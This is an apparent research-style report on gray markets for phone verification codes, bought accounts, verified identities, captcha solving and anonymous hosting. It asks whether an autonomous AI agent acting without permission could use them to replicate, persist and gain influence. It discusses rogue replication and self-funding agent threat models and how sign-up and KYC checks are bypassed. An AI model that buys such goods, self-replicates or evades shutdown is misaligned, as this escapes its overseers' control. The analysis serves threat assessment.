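# Gray markets an autonomous AI agent could use to buy accounts, followers and compute

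## What these markets sell and which checks they get around

Gray markets are websites, forums and chat channels that openly sell things the large internet platforms forbid their users to buy. A customer can order followers for a social media page, an account someone else opened years ago, a phone number for the few minutes it takes to receive a sign-up code, or answers to the puzzles websites use to block bots. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, describes a "transnational grey market" of informal businesses, often in places with little legal oversight.

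The usual customers in these markets are people promoting something or committing fraud. An autonomous agent could also be a customer. Such an agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser and a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. If it can fill in forms and make payments, it can in principle buy from these markets, even when nobody has told it to. How much it could gain depends on the checks that limit who can get an account, an audience or a server, and on which of those checks sellers already offer ways around.

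### Why platforms check anyone at all

Most internet accounts are free, which only works while each person opens one or two. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) described an implicit bargain in which users get free email and social networking in exchange for looking at some advertising. Someone who opens ten thousand email accounts to send spam uses the service without looking at the advertising. Platforms therefore put checks at sign-up. A check can require a little money or effort for each new account, which is a small burden for someone who wants one account but a large one for someone who wants ten thousand. It can also tie the account to a particular person, so that someone who is banned can't easily open another.

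A captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, deters abuse only by making each account more expensive to create. A code sent by text message looks more like an identity check, and *Your Code is 0000* (Moreno, Matic and colleagues, 2023) notes that services relying on such codes assume each number belongs to one individual. But in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* (2012), Hearn, a Google engineer, told a mailing list for users of the anonymity network Tor that the company did not care who owned the number. The check was "just a throttle", because a thousand usable phone numbers are harder to get than a thousand captcha answers. Prices from the same period support this. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) reported that phone-verified accounts were 10 to 100 times more expensive than accounts without phone verification.

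In countries where shops must check photo identification before selling a SIM card, a phone number can be traced to a person. The University of Cambridge researchers give these rules as one reason why verification codes cost more in Japan and Australia.

A payment card's holder has usually passed a bank's checks, and a platform can link a new account to a banned one if both used the same card. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a study for the British regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked against fraud inside large platforms. The interviewees were most confident that a banned fraudster had returned when payment details, devices or network addresses matched those of a removed account. They complained that many platforms accept prepaid cards and other payment methods that a fraudster can use once and replace.

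The most demanding check is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which confirms who a customer is, usually with an identity document and often with a live face image. Banks run it routinely. Advertising platforms tend to reserve identity and business checks for risky cases, such as adverts for loans or investments. The check-mark badge on social media had a related aim. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) gives the badge's primary purpose as confirming who owns an account to prevent impersonation. After Twitter began selling the badge to the public in late 2022, an account impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly got one and announced that insulin was free.

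Few of the people who run these checks expect them to stop everyone. Gurley and Allen described the goal as making fraud not worth the effort, and Motoyama and colleagues judged captchas by comparing the market price of an answer with the value of whatever the captcha protects. Stricter checks also drive away honest customers. Hearn conceded that captchas work badly for blind users and that phone checks work badly for Tor users and people without phones. Companies that sell advertising keep the process easy because every extra step loses them legitimate advertisers. The checks therefore stay light enough for an ordinary person to pass in a few minutes, and a business that can pass them in bulk can sell the results.

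### The five goods

Fake engagement means paid-for followers, likes, views or comments that do not come from interested people. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a test-purchase study for a NATO research centre in Riga, found that commercial bots still mostly amplify cryptocurrency scams, commercial promotion and other non-political material, though the political part grows every year. The seller has already dealt with the sign-up checks. Fake engagement lets the buyer get around a judgement of popularity, since ranking software and human readers both treat a large audience as a sign that something deserves attention.

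Every fake like has to come from an account, so the trade depends on accounts. An SMS verification service lends the buyer a phone number for long enough to receive the one sign-up code needed to open an account. Such a service often relies on a SIM farm, a bank of devices holding hundreds or thousands of SIM cards. The seller can use one card to sell codes for hundreds of different platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind a Cambridge index of these prices, calls the trade in codes a cornerstone of online manipulation. In the year to July 2025, a code for use in the United States cost 26 cents on average.

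Other sellers deliver finished accounts. Scammers buy them to reach victims, and spammers buy them to replace accounts that platforms delete. Influence campaigns use them to run sock puppets, which are false identities presented as independent people. Accounts already set up to buy adverts are also on sale, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought them for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. When a buyer advertises through such an account, the platform itself distributes the message.

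An aged account, created long before its sale, costs more because platforms trust older accounts. According to Hearn, Google was already examining young accounts more closely in 2012 and sellers charged extra for old ones, but the trick did not work. That was one engineer's view of one company's defences, and the trade has continued. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), 30% of the accounts for sale dated from before 2020. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that an old account with a believable posting history gets past detectors that rely on age. The paper suggests looking for an abrupt change in behaviour, such as six years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political posts, but does not test this.

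A buyer needs a verified identity when a platform requires a document or a face scan, because a phone code won't pass those checks. Sellers offer forged documents, stolen ones, accounts that a real person has already verified, and the services of people who lend out their own name and face. The obvious customers are fraudsters and money launderers, along with people whom a platform has banned or whose country it does not serve. These goods defeat know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the main way a bank or a cloud company knows whom to hold responsible. A hijacked account can partly substitute for a verified identity. Gurley and Allen describe fraudsters taking over the neglected accounts of a musician and a local politician because such accounts may come with a badge, permission to run political adverts or a stored payment method.

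A captcha-solving service uses paid workers or software to answer "prove you are human" puzzles. In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues found that human labour had largely displaced software, since a website could change its puzzle before a new solver had paid for itself. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, later recorded about 425,000 solving requests over 92 days and identified what customers wanted. About 60% of the requests concerned Twitter, mostly attempts to create bot accounts. Others were for concert tickets, visa appointments or fraudulent claims in lawsuits.

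*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that services using human captcha solvers still operate. However, *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models able to read images already solved many recognition puzzles cheaply and reliably. Six harder types cost ten to a hundred times as much per success, but models have improved considerably since then. Of the five goods, captcha answers are probably the one an AI agent would least need to buy.

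Anonymous compute is computing that a customer rents without giving real identification. One form is bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents out servers, asks few questions about customers and ignores abuse complaints. Another is an account at an ordinary cloud company opened under a false or borrowed name. Typical customers are spammers and malware operators, because a normal host would shut them down after complaints. Others just want privacy. Renting this way gets around payment card checks, sometimes identity document checks, and the staff who would otherwise act on complaints. An AI agent needs compute to run, but it doesn't need followers. Autonomous replication, in which an AI agent obtains money and computing and runs copies of itself without human help, requires servers that nobody switches off.

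### How one check leads to another

An account usually needs an email address or a phone number, and the email address may also need a phone number. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that when its researchers opened test accounts, Facebook accepted either a phone number or an email address, Amazon required a different number for every account, and Google generally required a number but let one serve two accounts. Phone numbers cost money. Rented computing needs a payment method and sometimes an identity document, which most ordinary ways of holding money also require.

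Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, ran into almost the same chain when it set out to publish a malicious software package during a security test. It needed an account at the package registry, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money.

This dependence helps defenders because anyone who cannot get a phone number cannot get the accounts that require one. The University of Cambridge researchers therefore call the phone number and its SIM hardware a choke point. The dependence also helps buyers once they have an email account with a large provider, because they can use it to open accounts elsewhere, and many sites accept a Google login in place of their own registration. Buyers can also combine services. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected phone and email verification services, with a captcha-solving service where a platform demanded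 one, and their software then registered accounts on four platforms automatically.

The need for money is harder to get around. Sellers of fake engagement mainly take cryptocurrency, which lets the buyer avoid a bank's questions when paying, but the buyer must still obtain the cryptocurrency. Some of the goods have free substitutes. Moreno and colleagues counted 17,141 disposable phone numbers whose incoming messages anyone could read on a public page. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study, found that criminals avoided the "intended cost" of phone numbers by using free internet telephone services. Many platforms have since started refusing virtual numbers, so free numbers probably work less well now.

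### Gray markets, black markets and lawful customers

A gray market is open trade in things that platform rules forbid but that are not always illegal to sell. A black market deals in plainly criminal goods, such as stolen card numbers and forged passports. Captcha answers and phone codes are mostly gray-market goods, while verified identities are mostly black-market goods. An account can be either, depending on whether the seller opened it or stole it.

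Laws on these goods keep changing, and the same phone code can be a gray good in one country and illegal in another. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule against selling or buying fake followers and views. It applies only if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake, and if they misrepresent the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose. The rule seems not to cover a teenager who buys followers out of vanity. A public relations firm might be liable, since the FTC's guidance lists such firms among those that can be. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and Russia has banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties.

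Many customers also use throwaway numbers for legitimate reasons, such as keeping their real number out of a company's database. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that draws online scammers into conversation with AI personas, and its researchers got the phone codes for the personas' accounts from a third-party service. Nearly 80% of the messages that Moreno and colleagues collected contained a one-time code or a single-use link. We would expect this from both privacy-minded users and fraudsters, and an investigator who sees only the purchase cannot tell the two apart.

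### Agents that criminals direct and agents that act without permission

The subject here is the unauthorised AI agent, which buys accounts or rents servers when nobody has permitted it to. A criminal can also use an agent as a tool to do these things, but then the criminal supplies the goal, usually the money, and often a name and a phone as well. Evidence about criminals, with or without AI, is used only where there is nothing better.

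An agent can take a step without permission while working on a goal that people gave it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the word "unauthorized" for access that Claude models gained to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases a model tried to stop the task. An agent might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and the extreme case is autonomous replication.

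In both situations, the agent has a harder time buying than a criminal does. A person can hold a real face up to a camera, buy a SIM card in a shop or put more money into a wallet. An agent acting without permission starts with only the money, passwords and tools it can reach. A criminal's successful purchase is therefore good evidence that the product exists and works, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have bought it alone.

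## The argument that an AI agent would turn to these markets

An AI agent runs on a computer that somebody pays for and can switch off. To keep running against that person's wishes, it would need another computer, and it has no passport, bank account or employer to help it rent one. Several writers have argued that such an agent could earn or steal money and spend it with suppliers who don't ask who the customer is. Most of them were writing about loss of control over AI and mention gray markets only in passing.

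### METR's rogue replication model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the best-known version of this argument, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. It begins with a model outside its developer's control, because somebody stole it, released it openly or failed to contain it. The model earns or steals money and spends it on computing power to run more copies of itself, which bring in more money. The copies spread across many small hidden clusters of machines, so that the authorities can't find and switch off all of them. METR found no decisive barrier to a very large population of such agents.

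METR's revenue estimate assumes that AI agents capture 5% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier by email and persuades an employee to send a payment. That share would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but agents would have to win it from human fraudsters. The stolen money usually goes to a bank account, and opening one requires passing a know-your-customer check. An agent earning at that rate would therefore already have a verified identity or a person willing to lend one.

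METR noted that a rogue agent is not a legal entity, which makes it hard to buy computing from large suppliers. It thought that shell companies would probably get agents past basic customer checks. Agents could also buy gaming graphics cards at retail, and METR estimated that these cards made up about 10% of the world's computing for running AI models. Agents could get only part of that, because gamers already own most of the cards and somebody has to take delivery of a new one and plug it in. Two years of data-centre building have probably shrunk the share too.

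### Agents that pay for themselves

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent could end up running on its own without being stolen or escaping. A developer launches the agent to make money, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and later loses interest, but the agent keeps earning and paying its own bills.

Their paper sets two conditions. The first is that, over a period such as a week, the agent's expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. The second is that working copies of the agent appear faster than companies shut them down (λspawn > λtakedown in the paper's notation). An agent with money to spare can rent another server and start a copy there. As long as new copies outpace shutdowns, the line continues even when each copy is short-lived,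 but it will die out if shutdowns are faster.

The evidence that agents can break even is thin. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a reported cost of about a dollar an hour to run one model, MiniMax-M2.5. At that price, an agent running around the clock would spend about $168 a week on the model, leaving about $32 for everything else. They acknowledge that most benchmarks test isolated tasks, which is very different from running a business for months.

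Freelance work may not pay much better. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, predicts that agents will compete with one another on gig-work sites until the pay barely covers their computing costs. It speculates that many would then turn to crime, where profit margins can be higher.

*AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* describes a simulation that estimated how much AI models could earn by stealing from smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, and a flaw in it can let a stranger empty it. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws and produced attacks worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218. Much stronger models have come out since, and an agent today would probably do better, but the contracts' owners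 can use the same models to find the flaws first.

Trading looks weaker as a source of income. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading* covers research on more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects sold as AI agents. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an agent was making the trades. People who bought the projects' tokens lost a total of $191.7 million.

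An agent that breaks even still runs on a company's server or under an account tied to an identity. Qu and colleagues call this a choke point, because whoever closes the account stops the agent, however much money it holds. Their solution is for the agent to copy itself to other servers, so that it can keep running if it loses any one of them. It would pay for the servers in cryptocurrency, since a wallet belongs to whoever has its secret key and requires no name. Some resellers of AI model access and some cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency.

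*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a 155-page survey by more than two dozen academic researchers, is more sceptical. According to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, the researchers concluded that cryptocurrency tools do not by themselves give an agent independent control. This seems right for accounts. A wallet lets an agent pay, but a cloud company that takes cryptocurrency can still ask for an identity document or close the account after a complaint.

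*Self-Sovereign Agent* has no separate entry in its break-even calculation for replacing accounts that companies close. In an invented example, a cloud account costs $20 on a gray market and one in four lasts long enough to be useful. Dividing the price by the share that survive gives a cost of $80 per surviving account. An agent with a weekly surplus of $32 would need two and a half weeks to pay for one. Account closures also make the survival condition harder to meet in two ways, because they shut down existing copies of the agent and stop new ones from starting.

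Qu and colleagues mention gray markets mainly as a place where an agent could earn money. They warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find that spam, phishing or other forbidden work pays better than honest work, and may drift into it even though its developer never intended that. Such an agent would probably also buy from these markets, because a spammer needs a steady supply of accounts.

The paper also answers the objection that cloud companies and governments would shut such agents down. It argues that central control affects how common the agents are but cannot stop them from existing. This is a weak claim, since a single surviving agent would make it true. Qu and colleagues add that rare things can still do harm, citing early malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But a botnet costs its owner very little per machine, whereas every copy of an AI agent incurs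 charges for model use. *On the Loose* calls this running cost the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI.

### Copying the program and buying the model

An agent can avoid the hardest part of METR's scenario by not copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026, describes agents built on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools and keeps notes for it between sessions. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The rest of the program can be downloaded, and the model stays on the servers of the company that sells access to it. A large model takes up about a terabyte, so it is slow to move, and it needs expensive hardware to run.

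In the essay's harmless example, a woman asks her agent to copy itself to a cloud company where she has an account. The agent logs in with her password, creates a server and downloads OpenClaw. It then copies over its own text files and starts the program, so that two agents with the same memory are running.

Without her help, the agent would need accounts with a hosting company and a seller of model access, and a way to pay both. It would not need a graphics card. Some hosts' free tiers would be good enough, so the model is the bigger expense. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers both this kind of copying and the kind in which the model itself moves.

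The essay lists four ways to stop such agents. The host can delete the server, the model company can refuse to serve them, financial companies can cut off their money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent software. Two of the four amount to closing an account, so an agent that persisted would keep needing new ones. Sellers of aged or verified accounts meet that need, although the essay doesn't discuss them.

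When the agent buys access to a model, everything it sends to the model passes through the model company's computers. The company can search that traffic for signs of a self-copying agent, even without knowing who the customer is. The agent could switch to another company or to a model that anyone may download and run. In March 2026 the essay's author thought that only the most advanced models could run for long periods as agents, but expected that to change.

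One reader of the essay calculated that one ether, a cryptocurrency coin, could fund one copy of an agent for about 500 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies bill model use) or a hundred copies for 5 million tokens each. The reader expected agents to split the money among many copies, because today's agents are bad at holding on to money and the loss of one wallet would then matter little. But if hosts and model companies link accounts that share payment details or network addresses, a hundred copies need up to a hundred separate sets of accounts, and phone codes and identities become a much larger part of the budget.

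The essay describes these agents as much less dangerous than a model that can copy itself, and compares them to computer viruses. It also predicts that they will appear sooner, because copying text files takes far less skill than stealing a model. If that is right, the first unauthorised agents to use gray markets would be trying to buy accounts.

### Followers and influence

An agent could also buy an audience to gain supporters who would send it money, run errands for it or argue against switching it off. The audience could also provide cover, because posts and payments that appear to come from many unconnected people attract less suspicion than the same activity from a single account.

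Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, made the fullest case that the number of accounts matters. They describe a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal with little human supervision, vary what they write and adjust it to the reactions they get. Older botnets were easy to spot because they posted the same text from many accounts. A swarm could join many separate communities, use each one's language and like its own posts until a fringe view looked like the majority view. They argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence, so the false appearance of a majority could change what most people think.

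They also predict that as AI-written posts fill feeds, readers and ranking software will rely more on follower counts and verification badges. If so, followers and aged accounts would become more valuable just as AI text becomes almost free. They want governments to disrupt the commercial market for manipulation, which they say sells everything from inflated follower counts to whole influence campaigns at "remarkably low costs".

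Schroeder and colleagues assume human operators, such as parties and governments. Their argument applies to an agent acting without permission only if the agent has some reason to influence a large public. They call their claims conditional and mention opposing trends, such as growing distrust of unverified posts. They also expect a swarm to win real followers by fitting in, so it may not need to buy any. It does need accounts, so phone codes would matter more to it than fake followers.

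There is good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI text influences people at least as well as non-expert humans do. In one experiment it cites, people's beliefs about trivia answers moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and 9 points after they talked to other people. Trivia is an easy case because few people are attached to their answers.

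Passing for human also seems to help. In an experiment on groups that had to agree on a description, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. This reluctance weakened when agents made up a large part of the group. Both results suggest that an agent would have more influence with many accounts that pass for human. However, the participants had no political or financial stake in the description.

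Sceptics point to evidence from real campaigns. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review of AI and elections, argues that mass persuasion mostly fails, no matter who attempts it. It cites a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. The review also says that repeating a claim does not make people believe it if they distrust the source.

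*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is a closer match because it covers an operation that used sock puppets. The researchers linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already agreed with it. In the last month before the election, users saw on average 4 Russian posts a day and 106 from national news media. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

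Schroeder and colleagues cite the same study but conclude that human staff were too slow and expensive, and that AI removes this limit. Eady and colleagues' numbers fit the sceptical reading better, because more output would still have competed with all that news and reached mainly people who already agreed. The advertising study also supports the sceptical reading, since those voters had each seen hundreds of adverts. Neither study covers long personal conversations with an AI system, which have shown the strongest effects in the laboratory.

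More accounts do not necessarily bring more readers, either. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content that appeared in users' feeds. None of these studies tested whether buying more followers makes an account more persuasive, which is the claim most relevant to the fake-engagement trade.

An agent might only need to persuade one person rather than shift public opinion. That person could be a donor, an employee who shares a password or a contractor who opens an account for it. A few believable accounts would be more useful for this than fifty thousand followers, and the research on elections provides little evidence about whether it would work.

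### Reasons an agent might not buy

An agent with no money cannot buy even a 26-cent phone code, so it must first earn or take some money. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that in some cases the operator may already have given the agent a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service.

A more serious objection is that an agent holding its operator's passwords already has an identity that passes checks, with a payment history and an old account behind it, and it could buy nothing better on a gray market. The woman's agent didn't need a false name to get a second server. But her credentials stop working once she notices and cancels them, so an agent has the most reason to buy if it expects to be discovered or has already lost its access.

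An agent could also steal compute instead of renting it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which models broke into computers and copied themselves along a chain of machines in different places. Hijacking a machine lets an agent avoid signing up for hosting. Large models need hardware that few ordinary computers have, so an agent that carries its own model would have fewer machines to choose from. If it copied only its program and memory, it could run on almost any hijacked machine, but it would still need access to a model elsewhere. Models' hacking skills are improving quickly, which may reduce demand for anonymous hosting more than demand for accounts.

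An agent could also hire a person. Qu and colleagues mention a platform through which AI agents already pay people to do physical tasks. A person hired to open an account supplies a real name and face, which is roughly what sellers of verified identities offer.

Gray-market sellers cheat, and an unauthorised agent can hardly complain to a bank or a court. *Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) tested sellers' promises that the Twitter followers they sold were authentic. It found that 90% of the purchased followers scored below 20 on Klout, a service that rated people's online influence and gave the average user about 40. A buyer can limit such losses by ordering a small batch first, as human customers do. A seller could also rob an agent through prompt injection. Qu and colleagues describe this as hidden instructions in a web page's text that an agent may mistake for its own, and one possible result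 is an unauthorised transfer of funds. A dishonest seller is well placed to try this because the seller writes the page that the agent reads.

Payments leave traces too. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so an investigator who identifies one wallet can see what it bought and perhaps find related copies of the agent. Nobody can switch off a wallet, as Qu and colleagues note, but courts and exchanges can freeze money when it passes through a company they control. The risk of being traced probably deters an agent less than it deters a criminal, who can go to prison. A trace harms the agent only if it leads to a server, account or wallet that someone can shut down or freeze in time.

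Models may also have no such aim. Qu and colleagues assume throughout that an agent pursues the goal its developer set and does not rewrite it. *On the Loose* counters that an agent needs no strange motive, because keeping its computing, money and passwords would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. That argument assumes the agent acts rationally, which models don't always do. The same essay notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they did not copy themselves or try to obtain other computing. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that advanced agents have tried to copy themselves elsewhere in controlled tests.

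A person can also give an agent its aim. *On the Loose* reports encounters with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-supporting agents. The essay opposes a complete ban on such agents because it would drive them from lawful work towards crime. By the same reasoning, strict identity checks could raise demand for false identities while making each one harder to get. Which effect would be larger depends on how well the checks work.

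### Which premises evidence can settle

Researchers can test whether an agent could buy these goods by giving it a small budget and seeing whether it gets through a sign-up form, a phone check or a document check without help. They can also make test purchases to find out what accounts cost and how many survive, which would replace the invented figures in the $80 example with real ones. Court records can show whether false identities have fooled banks and cloud companies, though the customers in those cases were people.

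Researchers could also measure an agent's income if they let it run for months and counted everything it spent. The agent would have to open its own accounts, because if researchers supplied them, the experiment would leave out one of the costs in dispute. They could also test whether bought followers make an account more persuasive by showing people identical posts from accounts with different follower counts and recording what they come to believe.

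The aim is harder to test. A single clear incident in which a model looked for money or accounts without permission would refute the claim that models never do. A long run of incidents without any such attempt would be reassuring about the models involved, but less so about later models with longer tasks and different training.

The premise that an agent could copy itself faster than its copies are shut down is the hardest to test. The speed of shutdowns depends on how hard companies and police try, and they would try much harder against a spreading population of agents than against an ordinary spammer. Records of past enforcement show how quickly sellers recover from a raid and how long bought accounts last under normal pressure. An analyst could use these records to estimate how fast an agent might replace lost resources, but not how fast it would lose them once companies and police were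 all looking for it.

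## Price records and test purchases of accounts and engagement

Some researchers record the prices that sellers advertise in these markets, which a program can do every day for hundreds of platforms. Others place orders, then track for weeks what arrives and how much of it the platform removes. Price records cover far more of the market, but they don't show whether anyone bought the product or whether it worked.

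### Phone codes

The largest price record is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what SMS verification services charge for a sign-up code. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found seventeen sellers, ranked them by website visits and concentrated on the top ten. The busiest site had about 16 million visits in three months of 2023 and the tenth had about 200,000. To enter the index, a seller had to let a program read its prices and stock, preferably without a login, and offer codes of similar quality to its competitors'. The researchers originally chose five sellers, but the University of Cambridge says the index now uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve.

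The team's paper in *Science* analysed daily data from July 2024 to July 2025 for more than 500 platforms. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) puts the number of countries at 197. The index weights each price by the number of codes on offer, so a seller with 100,000 codes counts for much more than one with 100. A large stock of cheap codes can pull the average down even if many of them fail.

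Prices differ widely between countries. A code cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and the identity rules described earlier.

Prices also vary by platform. WhatsApp codes averaged $1.02 and Telegram codes $0.89, while those for Facebook, Grindr and Shopify averaged 8 cents, X and Instagram 10 cents, TikTok and LinkedIn 11 cents, and Amazon 12 cents. Codes cost more for apps where other people can see the user's number. Someone posing as a Brazilian on WhatsApp needs a Brazilian number, but most Facebook users can't tell where an account was registered, so a buyer of Facebook accounts can use numbers from whichever country is cheapest.

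Anton Dek, who co-led the study, said prices also differ because sellers earn back the cost of a SIM card on codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then use the same card to sell codes for less popular platforms at a profit. A code for an obscure website can therefore be very cheap even if the website's checks are good.

Estimates of a code's typical price depend on which countries and platforms are included and how each is weighted. The *Methodology* puts it at around 50 cents, while The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that most codes cost less than 30 cents.

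The phone verification codes most useful to an AI agent may be those for services other than social media. COTSI also records code prices for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A code would complete only one part of signing up for these services.

The Cambridge researchers also bought some codes to test them. Codes from one big seller verified American Facebook accounts 21% of the time, and codes from another did so more than 90% of the time. If a buyer had to pay for failed codes too, each verified account would cost nearly five times the listed price at the first seller and about 1.1 times at the second.

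Dek attributed much of the gap to virtual numbers, which companies sell by the thousand for business use and which many platforms now refuse. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. Some platforms also ban the network address after a failed registration. An agent working from a single rented server could lose much more from such a ban than the price of the code.

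The index also records how many codes each seller has in stock, and sellers keep millions available for the UK, the United States, Brazil and Canada. These counts probably overstate how many accounts anyone could open, because the same SIM card may be counted once for every platform it can serve, and resellers may list codes that other sellers are also offering. The counts also don't measure sales, since a large stock could reflect either good supply or low demand.

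### Prices before elections

The same team looked for signs of political campaigns in prices on eight large platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Before elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. The team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

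They think influence campaigns caused the increase. A campaign that wants to message voters on WhatsApp or Telegram needs local numbers, so an election should raise demand for one country's codes. On Facebook, it can use accounts from anywhere, and a single election would hardly affect such a large market. This explains why prices rose only on the two apps where phone numbers are visible. A general shortage of SIM cards in the country would probably have raised Facebook prices too.

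Even so, prices can rise without higher demand. WhatsApp and Telegram might check new accounts more strictly before an election, so that fewer codes work and the working ones cost more. Sellers might also raise prices because they expect political customers, whether or not any appear. Sales records, which the index lacks, could help distinguish demand from shortage, because sales normally rise when demand pushes prices up and fall when a shortage does. A fall in stock would be less useful evidence, because stock falls both when customers buy more and when sellers have less to offer.

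If demand did rise, it could have come from domestic parties, foreign governments or scammers exploiting election news. Dek said that governments often use their own closed systems, which a public price index can't track, but he suspected they outsource some work to smaller sellers.

The increase is also small in dollar terms. Based on worldwide averages, it adds about 11 cents to the price of a Telegram code and 15 cents to that of a WhatsApp code, or between $100 and $160 for a thousand accounts. The increase is useful to researchers looking for a signal, but it would hardly deter a political campaign.

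### Plain accounts and established ones

A buyer can use a phone code to open an empty account, or go to a marketplace where owners list accounts that already have a history and an audience. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 of these marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. The paper gives the overall median as $157 in one place and $120 in another, so the figures for each platform are safer to use.

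The asking prices total more than $64 million, but this is a poor measure of the trade because sellers can ask any price, even $5 million for one account. The 345 listings priced above $20,000 account for $38 million of the total. The researchers only read public pages and bought nothing, so they could not tell whether a listing that disappeared had been sold or withdrawn.

The study recorded the age and follower counts of many accounts but did not estimate how much either one adds to the price. Comparing platforms doesn't isolate the effect of followers. Facebook accounts had the most followers, with a median of 76,050, but were the cheapest, while TikTok accounts had a median of 20,807 and cost more than fifty times as much. Only 40% of listings gave a follower count, so the price and follower figures come from partly different accounts. A proper estimate would compare accounts of different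 ages on the same platform with similar content.

Prices for plain accounts give a rough idea of the premium for an established one. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recorded average prices in three markets of 0.8 euro cents for a plain Instagram account sold in bulk and 1.3 cents for an X account. The median Instagram account in the earlier listings was listed at tens of thousands of times the price of a plain one. The difference reflects age, followers, content and perhaps inflated asking prices, but neither study separates these factors.

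A plain Instagram account cost less than the average phone verification code for Instagram. The seller must be getting phone numbers for much less than the retail price or registering accounts with email addresses instead.

The agent in the earlier example had $32 a week to spare. At real prices, it could buy several thousand plain Instagram accounts every week, but it would have to save for more than nine weeks to buy one established account at the median price.

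An agent might not get what the listing promised, either. The TikTok accounts that the researchers could look up on the platform had a median of 1 follower. These were not all the same accounts as the ones with advertised follower counts, and nearly half of the TikTok accounts they looked up had gone offline, so sellers may not have lied as much as the difference between advertised and actual counts suggests. Another 185 listings advertised verified YouTube accounts, but none linked to the channel. The researchers suspected that sellers were using the claim of verification to attract buyers.

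About 20% of the 11,457 accounts that the researchers could look up were offline. The share was 48% on TikTok, 46% on Instagram, 19% on X, 6% on Facebook and 5% on YouTube. The researchers attribute all of these losses to the platforms, although some owners may have deleted or renamed their accounts. The figures also describe accounts offered for sale, and a sale might make an account more likely to disappear because the new owner logs in from another place and posts different things.

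### Captcha answers

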